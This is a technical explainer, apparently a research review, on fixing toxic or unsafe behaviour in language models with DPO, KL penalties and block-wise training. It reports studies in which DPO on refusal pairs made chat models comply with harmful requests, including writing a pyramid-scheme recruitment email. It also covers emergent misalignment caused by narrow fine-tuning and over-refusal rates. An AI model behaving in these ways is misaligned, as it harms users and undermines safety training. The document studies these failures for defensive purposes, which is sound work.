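| Margin | 0 | 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5 | 0.1 × (−3 + 8) = 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

When the log-probability rises to −19, the chosen response is about 2.7 times as likely as before. When it falls to −23, the response has only a twentieth of its old probability. The loss and the weighting factor in the gradient (0.38) are the same in both cases, so training on this pair includes no correction for the probability the chosen response has lost.

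The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even while the training loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, though several groups had already observed it. Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, any probability that a pair of responses loses overall must go to other responses, about which the pair contains no information. In their terms, the displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

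### Why similar responses cause displacement

In the toy step above, the chosen word always gained because the calculation changed the scores directly. A real model condenses the context into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, and it has one output vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of the hidden vector and that token's output vector, which means multiplying them number by number and adding the results. A DPO step shifts the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's, which changes the score of every token.

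A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer "No" rather than "Never", and the hidden vector is (−1, −4). The output vector of "No" minus that of "Never" is (1, −1), so a step equal to this difference moves the hidden vector to (0, −5).

| Word | Output vector | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
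| No | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.844 | 0.498 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | −2 | −5 | 0.042 | 0.003 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0.114 | 0.498 |

The step lowered the loss by widening the lead of "No" over "Never" from 3 points to 5. But both words have negative values in the first dimension, and the value for "Never" is more negative. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" therefore gives a vector that points towards "Yes".

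Razin and colleagues prove a general version for responses of one token. Training pushes the chosen token's probability down more strongly the more its output vector aligns with the rejected token's, and the more the output vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between those two vectors. The proof simplifies a real network by assuming that training can adjust hidden vectors freely. They also prove that the chosen token cannot lose probability in this setting if training changes only the output vectors.

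For longer responses, the hidden vectors at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues combine them into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden vectors the model uses to predict the chosen response's tokens, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. A high score means the two responses produce similar hidden vectors.

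To test the score, the researchers took preference data for general assistants, formed sets of 512 pairs at five levels of CHES, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. On the UltraFeedback data, ranking the sets by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The chosen responses lost the most probability in the sets with the highest scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so a developer cannot find the risky pairs by looking for similar wording. A plain and an abusive continuation probably produce less similar hidden vectors than two polite refusals do, so on this theory toxicity repair should be less prone to displacement than refusal training.

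### From single words to lost refusals

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur without limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or long responses, which earlier researchers had blamed for it. In their prompts, they asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and the answers were single words. After a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps, with β set to 0.1. They repeated this with up to ten different prompts.

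When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell at one point from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, a lower-case "no" with a space before it had gained most, and "Yes" was no longer among the top three gains. The reversal of meaning therefore occurred early in training in this model. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to other spellings of the same word. The probability of the chosen response is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself.

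A second experiment, on a realistic task, had much worse results. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two responses to each of 435 unsafe requests. An automatic judge labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses were the same kind, a reward model was used to choose the better one. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

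DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and the drops on unseen prompts were similar. For example, Llama twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme before the training, but wrote it afterwards. Refusal was the only training goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

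The learning rate may have made the effect larger. Razin and colleagues tested five rates and chose the highest at which the loss still ended lower than it began. A cautious developer might choose a lower rate, but they would not detect the failure by watching the training loss, because it improved throughout.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy adds the NLL of the chosen response to the DPO loss, with an adjustable weight. This added term is the DAPT loss, and it trains the model to make the chosen response likely in itself as well as relative to the rejected one. Razin and colleagues compared this remedy with two changes to the data. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which left fewer than 20 pairs. The second used a "gold" set of responses written by other models and labelled by people, in which every pair contained one refusal and one answer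 that complied.

The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses, and what happened to refusals.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with NLL term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the NLL term |

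The NLL term stopped the displacement and prevented the loss of refusals. Filtering raised refusals further, even though the chosen responses still lost much of their probability. Because the two responses in each pair were clearly different, that probability presumably went to other refusals. For correcting behaviour, the contrast within each pair therefore seems to matter more than the probability of the exact chosen text. Filtering still helped when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when they kept more.

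DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024) subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. In the numerical example above, the chosen response's log-probability fell by 3 in the bad case. If the penalty counts that fall a second time, the margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2 and the loss rises from 0.474 to 0.598, while the loss in the good case stays at 0.474. Razin and colleagues discuss both DPO-Positive and the NLL term but tested only the NLL term, so their refusal results do not show how well DPO-Positive works.

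The newest proposal is from September 2026. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, separate the two jobs that the DPO loss does at once. One part of their loss compares the chosen and rejected responses without any reference model. The other part penalises each response separately for moving away from its reference probability, in either direction:

L = −ln σ( ln p(y⁺|x) − ln p(y⁻|x) + τ ) + w · Σ ln cosh( ½ ln( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ) )

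The sum covers the chosen and the rejected response. Cherednichenko and Klypa set τ to 1 and the weight w to 0.1. In the numerical example, this loss is 1.31 before training, 0.16 if the chosen response becomes more likely and 0.43 if it becomes less likely, whereas DPO treats the last two outcomes as equal. For large changes in log-probability, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the change, so it cannot dominate training as a squared penalty might.

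Cherednichenko and Klypa tested Suan on eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They trained each model on general instructions and then on about 27,000 safety preference pairs. The table averages their results across the eight models. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer, across four benchmarks. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refused, across two benchmarks. An automatic judge rated helpfulness from 1 to 5 on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions.

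| | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.8 | 3.0 | 4.31 |
| DPO | 6.1 | 28.5 | 3.93 |
| Suan | 11.7 | 5.7 | 4.37 |

Suan avoided most of the side effects. DPO made the models refuse more than a quarter of the harmless requests, whereas Suan only raised over-refusal from 3.0% to 5.7%, and it refused fewer harmless requests than DPO for every model on both benchmarks. Cherednichenko and Klypa also claim superior safety, but their figures show that Suan corrected behaviour less strongly than DPO, since attacks succeeded more often with Suan in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark.

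The comparison also favours Suan somewhat, because the researchers tuned its settings on three of the benchmarks later used to report results, while DPO and the other methods ran with their published default settings. The direct evidence on displacement comes from one model, Gemma-2, in which the chosen responses lost much of their probability under DPO but not under Suan. The researchers did not compare Suan with DPO-Positive or with an added NLL term, so it is unclear whether the new loss does better than these simpler changes.

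### What changes inside the model

A model that has stopped producing abuse may have lost the ability to produce it, or may still have that ability but not use it. Lee and colleagues investigated this in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. DPO on the standard toxicity pairs lowered the model's toxicity score on the challenge prompts from 45.3 to 20.8. Its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose about 8%, from 21.7 to 23.34.

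Each block of GPT-2 contains thousands of neurons. When a neuron activates, it adds its own vector, scaled by the strength of the activation, to an internal state that passes from block to block and finally determines the scores of the tokens. To find the neurons behind the abuse, Lee and colleagues used the classifier they had used to steer GPT-2 when making the training pairs. It recognises toxic comments from this internal state with 94% accuracy. They selected the 128 neuron vectors that aligned most closely with the classifier's toxic direction. Many of these raised the scores of swearwords and insults. Subtracting one of them from the internal state of the unrepaired model lowered the toxicity score from 45.3 to 30.5, which is good evidence that such vectors help to cause the abuse.

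DPO barely changed these vectors. Lee and colleagues compared the weights before and after training and found cosine similarities above 0.99 throughout the model, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. But the toxic neurons activated less after training. Small changes across many neurons in earlier blocks had shifted the internal state away from the region where the toxic neurons respond. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic parts of the network rather than erasing them. The repaired model's predictions fit this account. After "Holy", its most likely continuation changed from a swearword to "cow", but the swearword was still among the top five.

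Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL constraint in DPO kept the weight changes small. They did not test this by training without the constraint, and a short run with a low learning rate might have had the same effect.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that DPO barely changes the weights but dispute how much of its effect the toxic neurons explain. They used the same training pairs and challenge prompts with four models. To isolate the effect of a group of neurons, they set only that group's activations in the original model to their average values after DPO. If lower activations in the toxic neurons explained the repair, changing those neurons alone should have reproduced most of it. The table gives average scores from Detoxify, a different toxicity classifier with a scale from 0 to 1.

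| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and only about 3% in Llama and 2% in Gemma. Lee and colleagues' explanation therefore covers a minority of the effect in GPT-2, the model they studied, and almost none of it in the newer Llama and Gemma.

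Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts in very many neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, so the repair is the net effect. The researchers divide the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether a neuron's vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. In these groups, neurons that point towards toxicity became less active and those that point away from it became more active.

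Changing all four groups together reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect. This supports a distributed mechanism, but less strongly than it might seem, because the groups contain, by definition, the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity. Changing them while leaving out the neurons that worked in the other direction was always likely to have a large effect. In a stronger test, which used no information from a model repaired with DPO, Yang and colleagues edited activations at runtime according to each neuron's direction relative to toxicity. This matched or beat DPO's toxicity scores in all four models. However, the edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real continuations than the DPO models' did.

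They also found that DPO raised perplexity more in other models than in GPT-2. On WikiText-2, perplexity rose by about 7% in GPT-2, 28% in Mistral, 72% in Gemma and 112% in Llama, although the weights had again barely changed direction. GPT-2 had written the chosen responses in the training pairs, so only GPT-2 was trained on its own text. This may explain part of the difference, as it would for DAPT, but the models also differ in size, architecture and original training data.

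Both studies found the original toxic components almost intact after DPO, which implies that later changes to a repaired model could bring the fault back.

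## How can continued training be kept from changing everything else?

The loss in plain DAPT depends only on the good responses, so it does nothing to prevent changes in the model's other behaviour. To limit these changes, researchers have tried either penalising the model for departing from its old predictions on normal text or training only a small part of the network at a time.

### The DAPT+KL loss

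DAPT+KL adds the KL divergence from the repaired model p to the reference model p_ref:

L = α · NLL(good responses) + KL( p ‖ p_ref ) on normal text

At each position in the normal text, both models give a probability distribution for the next token, and the penalty measures how far apart these distributions are. The coefficient α sets the weight of the repair relative to the penalty. Imtiaz and colleagues tuned α and chose 0.5, so one unit of KL divergence counts as much as two units of NLL.

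Their normal text was each model's own unprompted output, excluding samples that the Perspective API scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Without this filter, the penalty would also discourage the model from changing its predictions within abusive passages.

The reference model gives insults some probability even in harmless text, but the direction of the KL keeps the penalty for dropping them small. If the repaired model removes words with a total probability of m and keeps the probabilities of the rest in proportion, the penalty at that position is −ln(1 − m), which is 0.105 when m is 0.1 and 0.001 when m is 0.001.

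### One training step

A step of DAPT+KL works as follows:

1. The software takes a batch of good responses and runs the current model on it to get the NLL.
2. It takes a batch of normal text and runs both the current model and the frozen reference model on it to get the KL divergence.
3. It multiplies the NLL by α, adds the KL divergence, computes the gradient and updates the current model's weights.

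This takes three forward passes, compared with one for plain DAPT. Imtiaz and colleagues repaired GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion, from the research group EleutherAI). In all three, the penalty raised the computation per token by about two thirds and peak memory by 15% to 26%. Training still finished sooner, in 46% to 71% of the time plain DAPT took on the same hardware. DAPT+KL used a learning rate five times as high and needed far fewer steps.

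The penalty has no effect on the first step because the two models are still identical, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The penalty begins to act only after the repair has changed some predictions on normal text.

Suppose the toy weather model has drifted from probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for "rain", "snow" and "fog" to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the three scores is then −0.21, 0.09 and 0.12. The penalty therefore raises the score for "rain" and lowers the other two, in proportion to how far the model has moved. Training settles where the penalty balances the pull of the good responses, which usually leaves some drift.

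### What the penalty cannot protect

The penalty depends only on the model's predictions on the normal text. If none of the samples contains French, the repaired model could lose its French without increasing the loss. It may keep some French because French and English depend on many of the same weights, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

Rare behaviour is hardly safer. The repair of GPT-Neo used about 6,800 normal texts (1,700 steps with batches of four), so a kind of writing that appears once in 10,000 samples would probably come up once or not at all.

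The normal text that Imtiaz and colleagues made has further gaps. They used nucleus sampling, so the text contains fewer unusual words and passages than the model could produce. Their toxicity filter is also likely to remove too much African-American English, because the Perspective API disproportionately flags it as toxic. Plain DAPT already tends to damage the model's handling of this dialect.

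For a chat model, unprompted samples may also miss behaviour that appears only in response to particular requests. Refusals are one example, so a developer who wants to preserve them needs normal text that includes dangerous requests.

### Mixing normal text into the training data

A simpler protection is to add normal text to the training data and apply the ordinary next-token loss to all of it. This needs no reference model, so it saves a forward pass and the memory for a second set of weights.

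However, mixing gives the model a different target from the KL penalty. Suppose a normal text about the weather continues with "snow". Before the model has drifted, the KL penalty does not change it, whereas the next-token loss already raises the probability of "snow" and lowers those of "rain" and "fog". If the text was sampled from the reference model's unmodified distribution, these changes cancel out over many texts. Mixing is then equivalent, on average, to penalising the KL divergence from the reference model to the repaired one, which is the reverse of the direction used in DAPT+KL. Mixing is also noisier, because each position supplies one sampled token instead of a whole distribution.

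If the text comes from another source, the pushes don't cancel, and the model drifts towards the style and content of that source. Even the model's own samples cause some drift if nucleus sampling has cut off the less probable words. DAPT+KL avoids this bias because it uses the samples only as context and takes its target from the reference model's full distribution.

### A test of both protections

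In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty and mixing on the same training runs. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. A customer of a company's fine-tuning service could cause this, deliberately or not. The researchers tried to prevent a fault during training rather than repair one afterwards, but a repair also has to limit side effects.

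The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, each on a data set of 5,400 subtly harmful answers. One data set contained insecure code, and the others contained bad legal, medical or security advice. They then asked each trained model open-ended questions on other subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence. They also asked held-out questions on the training subject to check whether the model had learned the behaviour it was trained on.

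They computed their KL penalty on the training examples themselves, unlike the one in DAPT+KL. Its weight, λ, multiplies the KL divergence, so a larger λ means a stronger penalty. For mixing, they added ordinary chat examples equal to 5% of the training data. They either picked these at random or chose examples, excluding refusals, that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the original model did.

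The table averages the results over the four data sets. All values are percentages of answers.

| Protection | Misaligned, other subjects | Incoherent, other subjects | Misaligned, training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL, λ = 0.01 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 36.2 |
| KL, λ = 0.03 | 10.7 | 3.7 | 34.4 |
| KL, λ = 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| KL, λ = 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| KL, λ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
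| Random chat examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected chat examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

A penalty with λ = 0.1 removed about nine tenths of the misalignment on other subjects, but it also removed almost half of what the model would otherwise have learned. At λ = 0.3, the model learned very little. Although the model was being trained to give harmful advice, Kaczér and colleagues count the lost learning as a drawback because the penalty may also block legitimate training. In a repair, it could block the wanted behaviour, which the model also learns from the training data.

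Mixing in chat examples did not block any of the learning and gave comparable protection in this model. In the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it protected less well than the KL penalty. Misalignment on other subjects averaged 30.3% without protection, 2.8% with the KL penalty at λ = 0.1, and 4.5% to 5.2% with mixing. Most of these scores come from single training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

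The source of the added text also mattered. When Kaczér and colleagues raised the share of random chat examples to 20%, incoherent answers from the 7-billion-parameter model rose to 30%. The figure was 14% when the original model had written the responses. This fits the expectation that training on text from elsewhere makes a model's output more like that text.

The results for strong penalties don't carry over directly to DAPT+KL. With α at 0.5, the KL divergence has twice the weight of the repair loss, more than at any λ in the table. Yet two of the three models that Imtiaz and colleagues repaired this way became far less toxic. The models and data differ, but a penalty on normal text should interfere less with the repair because it doesn't act on the responses the repair is meant to change.

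### Tasks that the penalty stopped the model from learning

To test whether the protections hinder useful training, Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the operators swap meanings. At one level, a plus sign means multiplication and a multiplication sign means addition. The right answers are improbable under the reference model because it has learned the usual meanings.

With ordinary training, the model answered 30% to 38% of the problems exactly right at the three levels with changed operators. With the KL penalty, it got 0% or 1% right, the same as before training. Mixing in chat examples hardly affected learning. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the model scored 48% with the KL penalty and 37% without it.

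Improbable answers do not fully explain the result, however. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the right token a probability of one in a million. The combined loss is then lowest when the trained model gives that token a probability of about 0.69 or 0.91, depending on the direction of the KL. The model should therefore still prefer the right answer once training has converged. The penalty may have slowed learning too much for a single pass through the data, or the software may have scaled the two parts of the loss differently, but the experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

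The result was different on a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The untrained model got no answers exactly right. It got 41.6% right after ordinary training and 44.6% after training with the KL penalty. The answers in this task are phrases from the text in the prompt, so the model may assign their tokens higher probability than those of answers that contradict ordinary arithmetic.

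Kaczér and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model on school mathematics with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct and properly formatted answers. Without a penalty, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. It rose to 88% with a penalty weight of 0.1 and to 78% with a weight of 0.3, but fell slightly, to 61%, with a weight of 1.

A toxicity repair should be less likely to conflict with a KL penalty than a repair that has to teach facts or conventions contrary to what the model learned in pretraining. The polite continuations in the standard data are GPT-2's most probable output, so the reference model already gives them high probability.

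### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

A KL penalty is useful only if a smaller KL divergence means less damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a predictor of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. The best they found was the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on inputs from the new task.

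Most of the detailed evidence comes from a very small network. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it to recognise pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. For an even digit, any even number counted as correct, so networks with the same accuracy could differ widely in the probabilities they gave each answer. This let the researchers vary the KL divergence without changing how well the network had learned the task.

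They ran each of five training methods about 500 times, counting different settings and stopping points as separate runs. For each candidate predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL from original to trained network | 0.96 |
| KL from trained to original network | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
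| Change in activations, better of two measures | 0.55 |
| Change in weights, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| Change in weights, worst of three measures | 0.34 |

Both directions of KL worked well, which is reassuring because DAPT+KL uses the slightly weaker one. The researchers then worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence and trained the network on those. The network forgot less than it did with any other method they tried. This suggests that low divergence reduces forgetting in this network, rather than just being correlated with less forgetting.

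The evidence is weaker for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The same kind of curve fitted the results with an R² of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relationship in other small chat models trained on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. When one Llama model was trained on general knowledge, using a larger model's answers gave a KL divergence of 48.4 and an average loss of 28.9 percentage points on other tasks. Using the Llama model's own answers gave a lower KL divergence, 39.3, but a larger loss, 34.6 points. KL divergence can therefore distinguish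 training that causes little forgetting from training that causes a lot, but it's unreliable when two runs have similar values.

### Which text should the KL divergence be measured on?

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task because a general model has too many earlier abilities to test them all. In a repair, the prompts that bring out the fault are the equivalent of the new task. DAPT+KL computes its penalty on normal text instead, so Shenfeld and colleagues' results do not directly validate that penalty.

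On prompts that bring out the fault, the model has to change, so a developer cannot aim for a KL of zero. Instead, the developer aims for the smallest change that removes the fault.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove what that smallest change is when every response is either acceptable or unacceptable. Let p be the original distribution, S the set of acceptable responses and q any distribution that produces only those. Then

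KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p restricted to S) − ln p(S)

where "p restricted to S" means the original distribution with the unacceptable responses removed and the others scaled up to add to one. The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only if q equals the restricted original. The repair closest to the original therefore removes the bad responses and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged.

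In the toy example "My neighbour is a", the original model gave "teacher" a probability of 0.7, "friend" 0.2 and "moron" 0.1. Removing "moron" and scaling up the rest gives "teacher" 0.778 and "friend" 0.222, with a KL divergence of 0.105 from the repaired model to the original. A model that always answered "teacher" would also avoid the insult, but its KL divergence would be 0.357. Training the original model on its own filtered samples moves it towards the first distribution, while training GPT-2 on the standard toxicity data moves it towards something more like the second.

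The benefit of training a model on its own text also depends on when the model wrote it. Chen and colleagues trained models on correct answers the models had written before training began, and the models still forgot a great deal. Forgetting was mild or absent when the models wrote new answers at the start of each epoch. As training changes a model, its old samples become less typical of what it would now write. A developer who repairs a model with self-generated text might therefore reduce drift by regenerating the text between epochs, although the experiments did not include a repair.

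Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, which made little difference to forgetting except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. But reinforcement learning already uses newly written responses at every step, so the penalty may matter more in DAPT, where the training text stays the same.

### Training one block at a time

Imtiaz and colleagues argue in IRepair that updating every weight disturbs unrelated knowledge, and that a developer should change only the part of the model most involved in the fault. Shenfeld and colleagues' small-network results are a reason for caution, because the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly. If changing fewer weights helps, the reason must be which weights change and how they affect the model's output.

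IRepair chooses among transformer blocks, and it makes a new choice at every step:

1. The software takes a batch of good responses and the faulty responses to the same prompts.
2. It computes the NLL of the faulty responses and the gradient of this loss for all the weights in the blocks.
3. For each block, it squares the gradients of the weights, adds them up and takes the square root. The result is the block's gradient norm, which Imtiaz and colleagues call its sensitivity.
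4. It selects the block with the largest norm and freezes everything else.
5. It discards the old gradients, computes the loss on the good responses and updates only the selected block.
6. It starts again with a new batch, until the loss on held-out data has stopped improving.

In symbols, the sensitivity of block b is

S(b) = √( Σ (∂L_faulty / ∂w)² )

where the sum covers every weight w in the block. If one block had only two weights, with gradients of 3 and −4, its sensitivity would be 5. Squaring removes the signs, so the score measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the block, whatever their direction.

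IRepair uses the faulty responses only to choose which block to train. Unlike DPO, it never directly lowers their probability, and its repair loss is the same as DAPT's. IRepair+KL follows the same procedure but uses the DAPT+KL loss in the fifth step, again with α set to 0.5.

Training one block at a time can still change several blocks over the whole run. Imtiaz and colleagues expected the choice of block to change during training because the fault might be spread over several blocks, different examples might involve different blocks, and a block might become less important after some repair.

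Standard IRepair needs two forward passes per step, and IRepair+KL needs four. In two of the three models, standard IRepair used less memory than plain DAPT because its final update needs gradients for only one block. Imtiaz and colleagues set its learning rate to 20 times that of DAPT, reasoning that a small part of the model can take larger steps with less harm.

### Does the choice of block matter?

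To test the selection rule, Imtiaz and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. In the first, they averaged each block's sensitivity over 2,000 toxic examples before training, then trained only the most sensitive block throughout. In the second, they selected the least sensitive block at every step. The table gives toxicity scores on the challenge prompts.

| | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo | Average |
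|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 41.5 | 48.2 | 40.9 | 43.5 |
| **Without KL** | | | | |
| Most sensitive block at each step | 7.7 | 10.7 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Fixed block | 45.5 | 37.4 | 39.7 | 40.9 |
| Least sensitive block at each step | 36.8 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 41.1 |
| **With KL** | | | | |
| Most sensitive block at each step | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Fixed block | 39.0 | 4.3 | 40.6 | 28.0 |
| Least sensitive block at each step | 42.1 | 47.3 | 40.9 | 43.4 |

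The original rule was the only one that repaired all three models. Training the least sensitive block barely reduced toxicity, so the choice of blocks matters. Being able to change the selection also matters, because a fixed block worked only for GPT-2 XL with the KL penalty.

The failed repairs still caused drift. In GPT-2 Large, training a fixed block without KL raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 19.4 to 20.8, about as much as the successful repair did, and toxicity rose by 4 points. Training only a small part of the model therefore didn't limit the damage or reduce the risk of making the fault worse.

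Imtiaz and colleagues explain the exception by how sensitivity is distributed across blocks. In GPT-2 XL, the top block was about 28% more sensitive than the second, compared with 8% in GPT-2 Large and 6.5% in GPT-Neo. If most of the fault were in that block, repairing it alone should be enough. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because repairing the same fixed block without the KL penalty failed, leaving toxicity at 37.4, even though the distribution of sensitivity before training was identical. The learning rate may have contributed, since the tuned rate for IRepair+KL was two and a half times that for standard IRepair.

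These comparisons rest on one random seed per model, and Imtiaz and colleagues report tuned learning rates only for the main methods. A learning rate that suits switching between blocks may not suit training a single block thousands of times. They also did not test training a randomly chosen block at each step, which would show how much of the benefit comes from spreading the updates over the network and how much from measuring sensitivity to toxic text.

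### Does a large gradient show where the fault lies?

The block with the largest gradient norm is the one in which a small change to the weights would most alter the probability of the toxic responses. Imtiaz and colleagues describe blocks with large gradient norms as more toxic and as having a higher concentration of errors, which is more than the calculation supports. Such a block might produce the abuse, but it might also process grammar or context that all text depends on.

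Imtiaz and colleagues report gradient norms only for toxic examples, so the selected block could be sensitive to all text. Training it would then put ordinary behaviour at risk too. Measuring the norms on normal text, such as Wikipedia sentences, would help to check this. If the same block had the largest norm there, its high norm on toxic text would be only weak evidence of a specific link to toxicity.

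The score also has no sign, so it can't separate weights that may make abuse more likely from weights that may restrain it. Both kinds can have large gradients. Yang and colleagues found both kinds of influence when they examined how DPO reduces toxicity. The reduction was the net effect of small shifts in very many neurons, which is hard to reconcile with a fault confined to one block.

The gradient norm on toxic text also does not fall as the fault disappears. For the toy model, the gradient of the NLL of "moron" with respect to the three scores has a norm of 1.16 when the word's probability is 0.1. If a repair lowers the probability to 0.001, the norm rises to 1.28, because the insult is now further from what the model predicts. If the model instead gave "moron" a probability of 0.9, the norm would be only 0.13. A large gradient norm on toxic text can therefore mean that the model hardly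 ever writes such text. This effect applies to all the blocks together, so it may not change their ranking, but it makes the norm a poor measure of how much toxicity remains in a block.

The ablations are still good evidence that sensitivity helps predict where training will be effective, but they do not show that the selected blocks caused the toxicity. To test that, researchers could disable or replace those blocks' contribution in the unrepaired model and check whether toxicity falls more than ordinary performance does.

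## What does the KL constraint inside DPO hold in place?

The KL constraint inside DPO limits how far training changes the relative probability of the two responses in each pair. It does not directly protect anything else, because the loss is not computed on normal text. The rest of the model's behaviour depends on where training starts, how long it runs, the learning rate and which pairs are used.

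### How the reference model enters the loss

For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the log-ratio gap is

h = ln( p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x) ) − ln( p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x) )

This is the margin in the DPO loss divided by β, so the loss can be written as −ln σ(βh).

The reference probabilities never change, so they contribute one constant to the loss for each pair, ln( p_ref(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x) ). A developer could compute these constants once, delete the reference model and run exactly the same training. A different reference model with the same constants would also give the same loss, even if it behaved differently on all other text.

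The table compares this with DAPT+KL and with RLHF, whose objective is the starting point for deriving DPO.

| | DAPT+KL | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on which the models are compared | Normal text | Responses the current model has just written | Stored pairs |
| Quantity compared | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | Probability of each response | Gap between two responses |
| Can it reverse a change? | Yes | Yes | Only if some preferences disagree |

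In the usual form of RLHF, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, training subtracts β ln(p / p_ref) from the reward for each response the model writes. If the model starts writing strange text, that text appears among the samples and lowers the reward. DPO does not sample from the model, so strange text outside the preference pairs cannot affect its loss.

DPO's derivation starts from a KL penalty, but its loss has no KL term and reproduces the penalty's effect only under certain conditions. A table of repair methods can therefore list DPO as having no KL regularisation.

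### When the loss fails to enforce the constraint

DPO and KL-constrained RLHF have the same solution if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs cover every response the model might give, and training reaches the optimum. Real preference data covers only a tiny fraction of those responses.

Suppose a developer repairs the toy model that continues "My neighbour is a", using only comparisons between "teacher" and "moron". People prefer "teacher" 90% of the time, and β is 1. The loss is lowest when "teacher" is 63 times as likely as "moron", up from 7 times before the repair. Both repaired models in the table have this ratio.

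| | teacher | friend | moron | KL from repaired to reference |
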